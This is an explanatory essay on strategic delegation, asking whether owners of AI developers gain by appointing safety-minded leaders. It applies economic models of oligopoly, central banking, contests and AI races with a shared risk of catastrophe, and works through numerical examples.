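# Appointing AI developer leaders whose objectives depart from profit maximisation

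## What it means to appoint a leader who does not maximise profit

Strategic delegation means giving decisions to an agent whose goals differ from one's own, because rivals will respond to those goals. Economists developed the idea for ordinary industries, where an owner might hire a manager who cares about sales as well as profit. The same reasoning applies to companies that develop advanced AI. Some people who run and fund these companies believe the technology could cause a catastrophe, and an owner could appoint a leader who would give up revenue to make one less likely.

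A chief executive who delays a product for safety loses sales, and a competitor may take the customers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. Even an owner who wants money can gain from appointing such a leader, however, if the rival slows down too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In this model, a catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model implies that when one firm convincingly commits to going slower, its competitors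 should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off.

A profit-maximising chief executive will struggle to make a promise to go slowly convincing, because the company may profit from breaking it once its rivals have slowed down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) derives this result for a voluntary pledge among AI developers, each of which still gains by speeding up from the slow pace that would suit them jointly. A leader who wants to avoid a catastrophe for its own sake would be less tempted to speed up. An owner who cares only about money might therefore hire such a leader, because that leader would refuse to break the promise when the owner later wants to.

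### Three reasons for the same appointment

An owner may also choose such a leader for reasons unrelated to rivals, the simplest being that the owner shares the leader's aim. A public owner, such as a state or a foundation bound to a mission, counts harm and benefit outside the firm as well as the return on its stake, so it values a leader's caution for its own sake. The appointment makes that one developer more careful, but whether it makes anyone safer depends on the other developers. *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* assumes that the risks are real, that safe products are possible, and that socially minded funders will pay for them at the expense of profit. It still concludes that the organisation these funders create cannot minimise the harm from the unrestricted products that for-profit firms release.

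A developer might also appoint such a leader to reassure others. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) repeats a story that firms in countries without a strong tradition of business morality sometimes choose a few partners or directors from a culture where people take honesty for granted. An AI developer might hire a cautious chief executive to recruit researchers who worry about safety, win over nervous customers or calm a regulator. Nonprofit status can serve as a similar promise to customers. Such reassurance can work even if no competitor changes its plans.

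The appointment counts as strategic delegation only when the owner makes it for its effect on rivals. An investor owner, who is interested only in the financial return on the stake, can have this reason without caring about the leader's cause. Unlike the other reasons, it depends on competitors knowing who runs the company and what that person wants. If they could never find out, an owner who was counting on their reaction would have no reason to make the appointment, while an owner who shared the leader's aim would still make it.

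An owner's reasons are mixed, and outsiders will often be unable to tell which one led to the appointment. Schelling warned that observers can rarely tell a calculated commitment from an intuitive or accidental one. This may not matter much for the race, because rivals respond to what they expect the leader to do. An owner who appoints a leader purely out of conviction can therefore still change rivals' behaviour.

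### Schelling's delegates

The underlying idea is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The economist Thomas Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he came to it as a graduate student. Myerson, in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, quotes the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who credit Schelling with first pointing out the importance of being able to make firm commitments. A commitment here is a step that makes a later course of action credible because the person who took it can no longer easily depart from it.

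One of his examples is the sale of a house. The seller knows that the buyer would pay $20,000 if he had to, so the buyer cannot convince him that $16,000 is his limit. Suppose instead that the buyer is an agent. His board of directors has authorised him to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, and the seller knows this. The agent then gets the house for $16,000, unless the seller has already committed himself to a higher price, say $19,000, in which case there is no sale.

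The house-buyer's agent is bound by his instructions, but an agent can also bind the person who appoints him by having different incentives. Schelling's example is car insurance. A driver who threatens to sue over a collision may be bluffing, but an insurance company is more likely to go through with it because it has a reputation to protect in later claims. A leader who does not maximise profit resembles the insurer, because the leader is committed by their own goals rather than by the board's instructions. Schelling extended the point to military commanders whose motives are known, and even to irrational partners, whom a rational player may have good reason to choose.

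He also gave a small numerical game, shown in the table with his players relabelled. The rival moves first and picks left or right. The owner then picks top or bottom. A third person, the delegate, has no say at the start but receives a payment that depends on the outcome.

| | Rival picks left | Rival picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | owner 5, rival 3, delegate 2 | owner 0, rival 2, delegate 1 |
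| Bottom | owner 0, rival 4, delegate 1 | owner 1, rival 5, delegate 0 |

If the owner moves second, the owner will answer left with top (5 is better than 0) and right with bottom (1 is better than 0). Each answer is a best response, the action that serves a player best given what the others do. The rival foresees both answers and picks right, which gives the rival 5 instead of 3 and leaves the owner with 1.

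Suppose instead that the owner has irreversibly handed the second move to the delegate. The delegate will pick top because it pays the delegate more in either column. The rival now compares 3 with 2 and picks left, and the owner receives 5. Even if the owner has to fund the delegate's payment of 2, the remaining 3 is three times what the owner received before. The owner gains entirely because the delegate would also have picked top if the rival had picked right, although the delegate never has to make that choice.

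Most of the delegates Schelling describes are harsher than the people who appoint them, and they make threats believable, which gives opponents a reason to back off. A cautious leader of an AI developer would make restraint believable. The benefit of this is much less obvious, because competitors might relax or might see a chance to get ahead.

### Rogoff's central banker

The best-known example of appointing a restrained delegate comes from monetary policy. Workers and firms agree on wages based on the inflation they expect. Once wages are set, the government is tempted to create more inflation than they expected, because that raises employment in the short run. But workers and firms anticipate this and expect high inflation from the start, so the country gets high inflation and no extra jobs.

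Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed that society appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society itself does. People then expect less inflation, and less occurs. Rogoff explains the argument more plainly in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, and describes how the legislature would see it. Once wages are fixed, Congress sincerely wants the banker to set lower interest rates, and complains. It still reappoints him, because having him in office keeps people from expecting higher inflation in the next period.

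Because the banker cares unusually strongly about inflation, he does too little to protect employment when something unforeseen hits the economy. Rogoff's example is a country preparing for war that needs to inflate away part of its debt but has a central bank that cares only about inflation. The ideal banker therefore puts a large but finite weight on inflation. The same limit presumably applies to the leader of an AI developer, since one who would delay every release, however useful, would give up benefits that even a very cautious owner would want.

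Economists raised two objections that apply almost unchanged to companies. Matthew Canzoneri argued that the public can never be certain what a banker wants. Rogoff replied that certainty is unnecessary because a candidate's career, friends and past statements are informative enough to identify likely inflation-fighters. The other objection, which Rogoff considered more fundamental, is that the government will overrule the banker as soon as the two seriously disagree, so the banker's independence is an illusion. Rogoff answered that changing the law takes hearings and debate, and that those who gain from low inflation can use the delays. He admitted that the theory of such friction was unfinished.

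Economists also disagreed about whether to appoint someone with unusual preferences at all. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* argues that, at least where unemployment does not persist from one period to the next, a suitably low inflation target works better than a conservative banker, because it avoids the extra swings in employment that such a banker would cause. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, reply that a conservative banker can still be worth appointing when the government cannot write instructions for every contingency. That condition seems likely to hold for AI, where nobody can list in advance every capability that would justify a delay.

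Rogoff's case differs from an AI race in two ways that weaken the analogy. First, a central bank has no competitor, and appointing the banker changes the behaviour of wage setters. Second, Congress keeps the banker on because there will always be another round of wage contracts, whereas an owner near the end of a race for one very large prize has less of a future to protect and so less reason to keep a leader who is holding the firm back.

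### What the leader decides and what the owner keeps

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints the chief executive, and the chief executive sets the firm's strategy. Voting power need not be proportional to a share of the profits. Some shares carry extra votes, and a founder, foundation or trust may have a legal right to name directors while receiving little or none of the profit. For the purposes of strategic delegation, the owner is whoever holds the shares or legal rights that determine who appoints and dismisses the leader, however much of the profit they receive.

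The chief executive of an AI developer decides, among other things, when to release a new model, whether to wait for more testing, and how to divide computing power. Gan distinguishes three uses that compete for the same chips: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. In his illustrative baseline, a developer at full speed puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research, and 45 percent into serving customers. A leader can change those shares, or pause capability research while safety research continues.

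The owner keeps cruder powers. The board can dismiss the chief executive, investors can refuse to fund the next data centre unless the company speeds up its plans, and shareholders can sell the company to a buyer who appoints a different leader. None of these requires the owner to overrule any decision about safety. The owner may not have to use them at all, since a leader who expects to be dismissed for going slowly may decide to hurry.

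### Whether rivals respond, and whether the appointment lasts

In a race between developers, *speed* means the resources a developer puts into advancing capabilities rather than safety. A firm that moves chips from safety research to training its next model increases its speed. A *shared hazard* is a risk of catastrophe that any developer's speed increases and all developers bear. If one of three firms loses control of a dangerous system, the other two may lose everything as well. In Gan's model, each of three developers takes into account only a third of the hazard its own speed adds but keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier, so they all go faster than they would jointly choose to.

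A leader can improve matters in such a race by slowing their own firm down, but the size of the improvement depends on how the other firms respond. Actions are *strategic complements* when a firm's best response to a rival doing less is to do less too. Advertising can work this way, since one of two shops may need to advertise less if the other cuts its budget. Actions are *strategic substitutes* when the best response is to do more. For example, when one oil producer pumps less, the price rises, and the others gain by pumping more.

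Definitions alone cannot settle which of these describes AI development. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a credible slowdown by one firm spreads to its competitors. Gan finds that when one developer shows modest restraint, rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize for winning is compared with what each firm keeps regardless of the outcome. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race adjusted to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option. This is a reason to take reactions seriously, though the players were responding to an opponent's moves, not to news of a new leader.

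The leader's goals could also matter more directly. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. They add that if firms counted any of the loss to society, a slower pace would be easier to sustain. A board that appoints a leader who counts such losses moves its firm in that direction, as long as the leader stays in the job.

The evidence therefore has to show whether rivals slow down when one developer does, and whether a cautious leader keeps the job when investors rather than the public hold the decisive stake. The second question affects the first, because rivals have little reason to slow down if they expect an investor owner to replace the leader as soon as caution becomes expensive.

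## How a manager's goals change what rivals do

Economists worked out how rivals respond to a manager's goals by studying firms that sell ordinary products. *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (Vickers, 1985) contains an early model. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) and *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) developed the idea further for markets with only a few sellers. The owners in these models care only about profit, so they give a manager another goal only if doing so influences a competitor.

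The game has two stages. Each owner first chooses an objective for the firm's manager, who corresponds to the leader of an AI developer. The managers then learn each other's objectives and compete. An owner works out how the managers would compete under each pair of objectives, then picks the objective that earns the firm the most. Fershtman and Judd assume that owners rarely change these objectives and that managers know their rivals' objectives, partly because managers who compete repeatedly would eventually learn them.

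### The objective an owner gives the manager

In Fershtman and Judd's model, the manager tries to make the following sum as large as possible:

*w* × profit + (1 − *w*) × sales revenue

Sales revenue is the price times the number of units sold, and profit is sales revenue minus the cost of production. The owner chooses *w*, the weight on profit. If *w* is 1, the manager maximises profit. If *w* is less than 1, the manager counts only part of the cost of each unit and so wants to sell more than a profit-maximiser would. If *w* is greater than 1, the manager counts more than the full cost and so wants to sell less.

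Vickers used a simpler objective, profit plus a bonus for each unit sold. *Strategic incentives for market share* (Ritz, 2005) shows that this is equivalent to putting a weight of *w* on profit and the rest on sales revenue when the bonus equals (1 − *w*) times the cost of a unit. If a unit costs 12, a weight of 0.8 on profit has the same effect as a bonus of 2.4 per unit. The weight has no effect when production costs nothing, because profit and sales revenue are then the same. The examples below have no production costs, so they use a bonus or penalty per unit.

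The bonus does not have to raise the manager's total pay. In Fershtman and Judd's model, the manager receives a fixed amount plus a bonus that depends on the objective, and the owner sets the fixed amount so that the total is just enough to persuade the manager to take the job. That total is the same whatever objective the owner chooses, so the profits in the examples leave it out.

An owner may not need a special contract. Fershtman and Judd point out that an owner who wants aggressive advertising can hire someone known to favour it. Ritz adds that a manager who overestimates demand will behave like one with a bonus for sales. By the same logic, a manager who believes that each unit does 3 worth of harm to the public, and counts that harm in full, will behave like one who pays a penalty of 3 per unit. The models therefore apply to a leader whom an owner appoints for their convictions.

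### When firms choose quantities

Suppose two firms make an identical product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If the rival makes 4 units, a firm that makes *q* units sells them at 8 − *q* each. Its profit is zero if it makes 0 or 8 units and highest halfway between, at 4. In general, a profit-maximising manager subtracts the rival's output from 12 and makes half the result. Two such managers each make 4 units, so the price is 4 and each firm earns 16.

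If the first owner pays the manager a bonus of 3 per unit, the manager behaves as though the price were 3 higher. The manager's best response is then to produce half the difference between 15 and the rival's output. Both firms are making their best responses only when the first produces 6 units and the second produces 3. The price falls to 3, and the firms earn 18 and 9.

The first owner gains because the rival cuts back. If the rival had kept making 4 units, the first firm's 6 units would have sold for 2 each and earned 12, so overproducing would have cost the owner 4. The rival's cut from 4 units to 3 adds 6 to the owner's profit, for a net gain of 2.

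If the second owner pays no bonus, the first owner's best bonus is 3. But the second owner can pay a bonus too. Each owner's best bonus is 3 minus a quarter of the other's, so both settle on 2.4. Each manager then produces 4.8 units, the price falls to 2.4, and each firm makes a profit of 11.52. The table shows the profits if each owner can pay either no bonus or 2.4, with the first owner's profit given first.

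| | Second owner pays no bonus | Second owner pays 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First owner pays no bonus | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| First owner pays 2.4 | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

Each owner earns more by paying the bonus, whatever the other does, yet both earn less than if neither paid it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Customers get more units at a lower price. Sklivas describes the result as closer to perfect competition than the usual outcome when firms choose quantities.

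Hiring a restrained manager lowers the owner's profit in this market. If the first owner's manager faces a penalty of 3 per unit, the first firm makes 2 units and the rival expands to 5. The price rises to 5, and the firms earn 10 and 25. The owner earns 6 less than with a profit-maximising manager, and the rival earns 9 more. Total output falls only from 8 units to 7, because the rival replaces half of what the first firm cut.

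Fershtman and Judd acknowledge that owners might escape the dilemma if they could order their managers to make a fixed number of units. A manager under such an order would ignore the rival's bonus, so neither owner would gain by offering one, and each firm could go on earning 16. They reply that owners rarely know in advance how strong demand will be, so owners want managers who can adapt to it. A manager who can adapt to demand will also respond to a rival's bonus, so the rival's owner can gain by offering one.

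### When firms choose prices

The result reverses if the firms sell products that are similar but not identical and compete by setting prices. Suppose each firm's unit sales equal 12 minus twice its own price plus the rival's price, again with no costs. A profit-maximising manager now charges 3 plus a quarter of the rival's price. Two such managers each charge 4, sell 8 units and earn 32.

In this market, the owner wants a manager who charges more than a profit-maximiser would. The best penalty for one owner acting alone is about 0.54 per unit. The manager then raises the price to 4.29, and the rival raises its own price by less, to 4.07.

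| | Prices | Units sold | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both managers maximise profit | 4, 4 | 8, 8 | 32, 32 |
| First owner appoints a manager who prices higher | 4.29, 4.07 | 7.50, 8.14 | 32.14, 33.15 |
| Both owners appoint such managers | 4.36, 4.36 | 7.64, 7.64 | 33.32, 33.32 |

The owner who commits gains 0.14, while the rival gains 1.15, about eight times as much. The rival can raise its price and still undercut the first firm, so it also gains some of the first firm's customers. Each owner would rather the other made the appointment, but neither does better by waiting. If the other owner has already appointed the manager in the last row of the table, an owner who keeps a profit-maximiser earns 33.17, and one who appoints the same kind of manager earns 33.32.

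These gains are small. The first owner gains 0.14, less than half a percent of the firm's profit, so even a modest cost of finding the right manager would cancel it. The bonus in the quantity example raised the first owner's profit by an eighth.

The manager can also be too restrained. With a penalty of 3 per unit, the first firm charges 5.60 and the rival charges 4.40. The rival earns 38.72 and the first owner earns 29.12, less than if both managers had maximised profit. The appointment reduces the owner's profit once the penalty exceeds about 1.07 per unit. An investor owner who appoints a restrained leader because rivals will follow therefore wants only mild restraint, and a leader with strong convictions could easily go further.

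When both owners appoint managers who price higher, both firms gain and customers pay more. Sklivas describes the result as closer to collusion, though it is well short of full collusion, in which both firms would charge 6 and earn 36.

### The rule behind both examples

When an owner appoints a manager who departs slightly from profit maximisation, the owner's profit changes for two reasons: the firm acts differently, and the rival responds. The change in the firm's own action costs almost nothing at first, because profit is nearly flat around its peak. Whether a small departure pays therefore depends on the rival:

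gain to the owner ≈ effect of the rival's action on the owner's profit × the rival's response

In the quantity example, each extra unit the rival makes lowers the price by 1, which costs the owner 4 because the firm sells 4 units. The rival makes half a unit less for each unit the first firm adds, so the owner gains about 2 from the first extra unit. In the price example, when the rival raises its price by 1, the first firm gets one more customer, who pays 4. The rival raises its price by a quarter of the first firm's increase, so the owner at first gains about 1 for each unit the first firm adds to its price.

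The owner gives the manager goals that lead the rival to act in ways that help the owner's firm. With strategic substitutes, a rival backs off from an aggressive competitor, so the owner wants a manager who is more aggressive than a profit-maximiser, whereas with strategic complements the owner wants one who is less aggressive.

Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer distinguish the two cases in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (a 1983 working paper, published as an article in 1985) by asking whether more aggressive play by one firm raises or lowers what a competitor would gain from being slightly more aggressive itself. If it lowers that gain, the competitor holds back, and the firms' actions are strategic substitutes.

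Quantities are strategic substitutes and prices are strategic complements in the two examples, but *Multimarket Oligopoly* shows that either can be substitutes or complements. For example, firms that choose quantities can face strategic complements if a given percentage rise in price always reduces demand by the same percentage. Ritz shows that the rival's response depends heavily on the shape of the demand curve. When demand is a straight line, as in the quantity example, the rival cuts half a unit for each unit that the first firm adds. This response shrinks towards zero as the curve becomes more bowed, and would change sign with enough curvature. According to Ritz, a well-known limitation of research on strategic delegation is that most of its intuitive results require strategic substitutes.

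The owners of two firms in the same market may even want opposite kinds of manager. Fershtman and Judd describe a market in which one firm sets its price while the other, for technical reasons, has to fix its quantity. The owner of the price-setting firm wants an aggressive manager, because the other firm will then produce less. The owner of the quantity-setting firm wants a restrained manager, because the price-setting firm will then keep its price high.

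### More firms, moves in sequence and other kinds of pay

With more firms, each owner has less influence over the market, and the best bonus eventually shrinks. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2011) gives the formula for firms that choose quantities at the same time. With *n* firms and the demand used above, the best bonus is 12 × (*n* − 1)/(*n*² + 1), which is 2.4 for two or three firms and about 1.07 for ten. Fershtman and Judd prove that as the number of firms grows without limit, managers end up maximising profit. A monopolist also wants a profit-maximiser, since it has no rival to influence. Strategic delegation therefore matters most when a few firms compete.

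Owners can lose more from the dilemma even when the bonus is smaller. With three firms, each earns 4.32 if all the owners pay the bonus and 9 if none do. The loss is 52 percent, compared with 28 percent for two firms.

The order in which managers act also matters. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos study firms whose owners announce all the bonuses before the managers choose their quantities one at a time. Without bonuses, the first of two firms to choose has the advantage. It makes 6 units and earns 18, while the other makes 3 and earns 9. Bonuses reverse this. The first firm's owner pays none, because a manager who moves first can already influence the other firm by choosing a large quantity. The second firm's owner pays 4 per unit. The first manager knows that the second will now produce a lot whatever happens, so the first makes only 4 units and the second makes 6. The firms earn 8 and 12. A firm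 that acts late can therefore earn more than its rival if its manager's goals are known early.

Owners can also tie pay to a comparison with rivals. In Ritz's model, the manager cares about profit and market share. Wanting a larger share makes the manager more aggressive but less responsive to the rival's actions. The rival's owner then gains less from having an aggressive manager, so competition is milder than when owners reward sales. In the quantity example, each firm makes about 4.64 units and earns 12.62, compared with 11.52 under sales bonuses and 16 if both managers maximised profit. Ritz also finds that an owner earns more by rewarding market share than sales, whichever of the two the rival rewards.

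Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, let the manager's objective include the rival's profit, with a positive or negative weight. In the price example, each owner would want the manager to value the rival's profit a third as much as the firm's own. This makes the manager less willing to undercut the rival, so both firms charge 4.50 and earn 33.75.

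If the same firms served the same customers but chose quantities instead of prices, each owner would give the rival's profit a weight of minus one fifth, so the manager would want to reduce the rival's profit. The firms would again charge 4.50 and earn 33.75. With profit-maximising managers, they would have earned 32 by setting prices and 34.56 by choosing quantities. Choosing managers' goals in this way therefore leaves owners better off if the firms set prices and worse off if they choose quantities.

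A contract that rewards a manager for a competitor's profit may be unlawful. Fershtman and Judd exclude such contracts from their model, partly because the contracts are so clearly a device for collusion.

### What the theory leaves open about AI

None of this shows whether speed in an AI race is a strategic substitute or a strategic complement. An AI developer sets prices for access to its models, as in the price example. It also builds data centres, which resemble a carmaker's factories, and Ritz treats a carmaker's capacity as a choice of quantity. But it also decides how much computing power to put into making its models more capable. If it puts in more, a rival could respond by putting in more or less, regardless of how the rival responds on prices and data centres. Models of AI races have to derive this response from assumptions about the prize for winning and the risk of catastrophe.

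A shared hazard gives an owner more to lose when a rival speeds up, because the rival's haste can now cause a catastrophe as well as take customers. In the rule above, this makes the first number larger, but the sign of the rival's response is still unknown. If rivals slow down when one developer does, an investor owner has a stronger reason to appoint a cautious leader. If rivals speed up instead, the owner has a stronger reason to avoid one, and might even prefer a leader who is keener to race than the owner is.

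A cautious leader could still slow the race overall even if rivals speed up. In the quantity example, the rival replaced only half the output the restrained firm gave up. If AI developers responded in the same proportion, rivals would offset only half of the leader's slowdown. A public owner might accept that result even though it costs the firm money, but an investor owner would not.

Knowing how AI developers compete might still not be enough to predict what they will do. Miller and Pazgal show that if owners can control both how aggressive a manager is and how strongly the manager reacts to the rival, almost any combination of prices and quantities can be an equilibrium. A leader's convictions could affect both the aggressiveness and the reaction. One cautious leader might go slowly whatever competitors do, while another might go slowly only as long as competitors do the same, and rivals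 would have reason to treat the two differently.

In the models, the rival's manager is assumed to be free to respond. If a competing developer has promised its investors a release by a certain date, its leader may be unable to slow down however credible the first firm's restraint is, like a manager whose owner has ordered a fixed output.

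## Whether a rival slows down when one AI developer does: the models

Unlike the sellers in Fershtman and Judd's model, AI developers compete for a prize that may go mostly to one of them and face the risk that an accident at any of them could ruin them all. Before anyone modelled an AI race, economists had studied delegation in contests, in research and in negotiations over shared environmental damage. In several of these settings, an owner does better with a leader who cares less about the shared danger.

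### Contests, research and treaties

*Delegation in Contests* (Baik and Kim, 1997) models a contest in which each contestant can hire a delegate to compete for the prize. To see what an owner could gain from the choice of delegate, suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If both maximise profit, each spends 25, wins half the time and expects a profit of 25.

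If the first owner appoints a restrained leader who will spend only 9, the rival's best response is to spend 21, because it no longer needs to spend 25 to be the likely winner. The first owner now wins 30 percent of the time and has an expected payoff of 21, while the rival's is 49. The rival's cut is too small to make up for the first owner's lower chance of winning. An aggressive leader who spends 36 also makes the rival cut back, to 24, because extra spending now raises the rival's chance of winning by less. The first owner's expected payoff is then 24, also less than 25. When the firms are evenly matched, neither kind of leader helps the owner.

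The result changes if one firm is weaker. Suppose the prize is worth only 25 to the weaker firm, perhaps because it has fewer customers, but still 100 to the stronger firm. With profit-maximising leaders, the weaker firm spends 4 and expects to earn 1, while the stronger firm spends 16 and expects to earn 64. If the weaker firm's owner appoints a leader who will spend only 1, the stronger firm cuts its spending to 9, and the weaker firm expects to earn 1.5. The stronger firm's owner wants the opposite kind of leader, since one committed to spending 25 would make the weaker firm give up and would raise the stronger firm's earnings to 75. So when there is a prize but no shared hazard, the firm with less to win gains from a restrained leader.

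Research complicates this because one firm's findings may help its rival. Zhang and Zhang (1997), in *R&D in a Strategic Delegation Game*, and Kopel and Riegler (2006), in *R&D in a Strategic Delegation Game Revisited*, study managers who invest in research before they compete in the market. In the earlier quantity example, suppose the rival's research lowers its own cost per unit by 1 and the first firm's by a fraction *s* of that. Once both firms adjust, the first firm's output changes by (2*s* − 1)/3 units. If nothing leaks, the first firm sells a third of a unit less, so it gains less from cheaper production and does less research. It sells a third of a unit more, and does more research, if everything leaks.

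The owner wants a leader who is unusually keen on research in both cases. When few findings leak between firms, the leader's keenness discourages the rival's research, which would hurt the owner. When most findings leak, it encourages the rival's research, which would help the owner. A shared hazard could overturn this conclusion for AI, because a rival's research might then harm the owner even if every useful finding leaked.

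The clearest case for a less cautious delegate comes from environmental treaties. *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting* (Buchholz, Haupt and Peters, 2005) and *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules* (Harstad, 2010) explain why voters may gain by sending a negotiator who cares less than they do. Suppose two countries can clean up a shared lake for a total of 12, and the voters of each value a clean lake at 10. Negotiators who share those values split the gain equally, so each country pays 6 and gains 4. If the first country sends a negotiator who values a clean lake at only 4, the negotiators have a joint gain of 2 to split. The first country then pays 3 and the second pays 9, so the first country's voters gain 7 and the second's gain 1. If both countries send such negotiators, the two together value a clean lake at 8, which is less than the cleanup costs, so they don't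 agree to clean it.

AI developers negotiating a joint slowdown would be tempted to appoint a leader who seems unworried about catastrophe, because such a leader could insist that the other developers give up more. This works only if the others need that developer's agreement, and it risks making the talks fail.

### When a shared catastrophe makes rivals slow down

When AI developers face a shared hazard, each has a reason to want its rivals to be careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a race in which a firm that cuts safety improves its chance of winning, which encourages its competitors to cut safety too. If this also works in reverse, a firm that becomes more careful takes some of the pressure to cut safety off its rivals.

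How strongly a firm responds when a rival slows down should depend on how much it minds losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* measures this with "enmity". A firm with an enmity of 0 is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, and a firm with an enmity of 1 gets nothing from a rival's victory. With three evenly matched firms, a firm with no enmity values a safe outcome three times as much as a firm with full enmity, because it benefits no matter which firm wins. An owner could therefore make a firm more careful by appointing a leader who does not mind losing, even if that leader is no more afraid of a catastrophe than other leaders.

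In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays a firm's arrival at AGI. If a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three authors work, also describes the finding that one firm's credible caution should make its competitors more cautious too. A likely reason is that a firm facing a slower rival needs less speed for the same chance of winning, so it can put more into safety.

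In the model, reaching AGI also has a positive expected value for the firms only if there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they race even though the expected value is negative. Dziuda explains, according to UChicago Harris, that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose rivals will build AGI anyway, with a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100. A firm that stays out expects to lose 50. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 55 percent, but if there is no catastrophe the firm has a one in three chance of a prize worth 60. It then expects to lose 46, so it joins, although it would prefer that nobody raced.

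*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar "suicide region", in which competition makes firms invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money, and concludes that racing is then the only rational strategy. This is harder for a cautious leader to change, because a rival willing to race at a loss might not stop when one competitor does. But a firm that races only because others do would have the most to gain from a commitment that slowed everyone, provided its rivals responded as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect.

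In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. With few competitors, firms may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to reduce that risk. UChicago Harris adds that a government project built to put safety first could encourage private developers to be more cautious. That would give a public owner a reason to create a careful competitor as well as to appoint a careful leader. *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* is more pessimistic about such a project, but in that paper the socially minded developer can limit harm only by competing with unrestricted products after the fact.

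### How much one developer's restraint achieves

Gan puts numbers on the response. Three developers each choose the share of their computing power that goes to capability research and keep to it throughout a takeoff period. The period begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three. Each developer tries to maximise:

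chance of no catastrophe × discount for arriving later × (*B* + prize × chance of winning it)

*B* is what the developer keeps if there is no catastrophe, whoever wins. In the main example, the prize is three times *B*. A developer that arrives one year before a rival has its odds of beating that rival multiplied by 2.5, but it can still lose.

When the three developers race, they spend half their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all three followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would finish in 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent. Gan took the 18-month and 75 percent figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as illustrations.

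The developers race so much faster mainly because they are competing for the prize. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing developer requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 of those points, ignoring the harm to the other two developers for 0.5, and ordinary impatience for 0.25.

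Gan then holds one developer to a lower research share and lets the other two respond:

| Restrained developer's research share | Each rival's research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three adopted the lower share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even when one developer almost stops capability research, its rivals reduce the share they devote to it only from 50 to 35 percent. This delays them by about two months, from 18 to 20, according to the model's formula, because growing computing power makes up for much of the lower share. The developer acting alone achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that a rule holding all developers to the same share would bring.

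That is still a fall of 18 percentage points, and most of it does not depend on the rivals. In the model, each developer contributes a third of the hazard when all three race. If the other two had not responded, the restrained developer's slowdown would have lowered the chance of catastrophe to about 61 percent, so their response accounts for the other four points. An investor owner, however, would have given up most of its chance at the prize to achieve this reduction.

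Rivals may also respond to mild restraint by speeding up. When one developer slows, each rival becomes more likely to win. This has two opposing effects. An extra month's lead now changes the rival's chance of winning by more, since a head start matters most when that chance is close to one half. But the rival also has more to lose in a catastrophe. The second effect is stronger, and rivals slow down, when:

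prize / *B* > *N* × (*N* − 2)

*N* is the number of developers. With two developers, the right-hand side is zero, so any prize makes the rival slow down. With three, the prize must be more than three times *B*, and with four, more than eight times. In the main example the prize is exactly three times *B*, so with three developers a very small act of restraint gets no response. Mild restraint therefore works best with two developers or a very large prize, and each extra competitor makes it more likely to backfire.

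One of the variations nearly describes a change of leaders. Gan supposes that each developer still wants the prize but counts all of the hazard its own research adds, instead of a third. Research falls from 50 to 3.1 percent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 percent. Leaders who cared as much about harm to the other firms as about harm to their own would behave this way, even if they were just as eager to win. If only one of the three developers had such a leader, its research share would probably be between 0.06 and 5 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would be between 57 and 65 percent.

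Spending more on safety reduces risk less than it seems to if developers don't also slow down. If every developer has to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, racing developers raise capability research to 75 percent by taking computing power from serving customers. The chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for the same safety spending under a common rule. A leader who funds safety research and shares the results could similarly lead rivals to speed up by reducing the danger that held them back.

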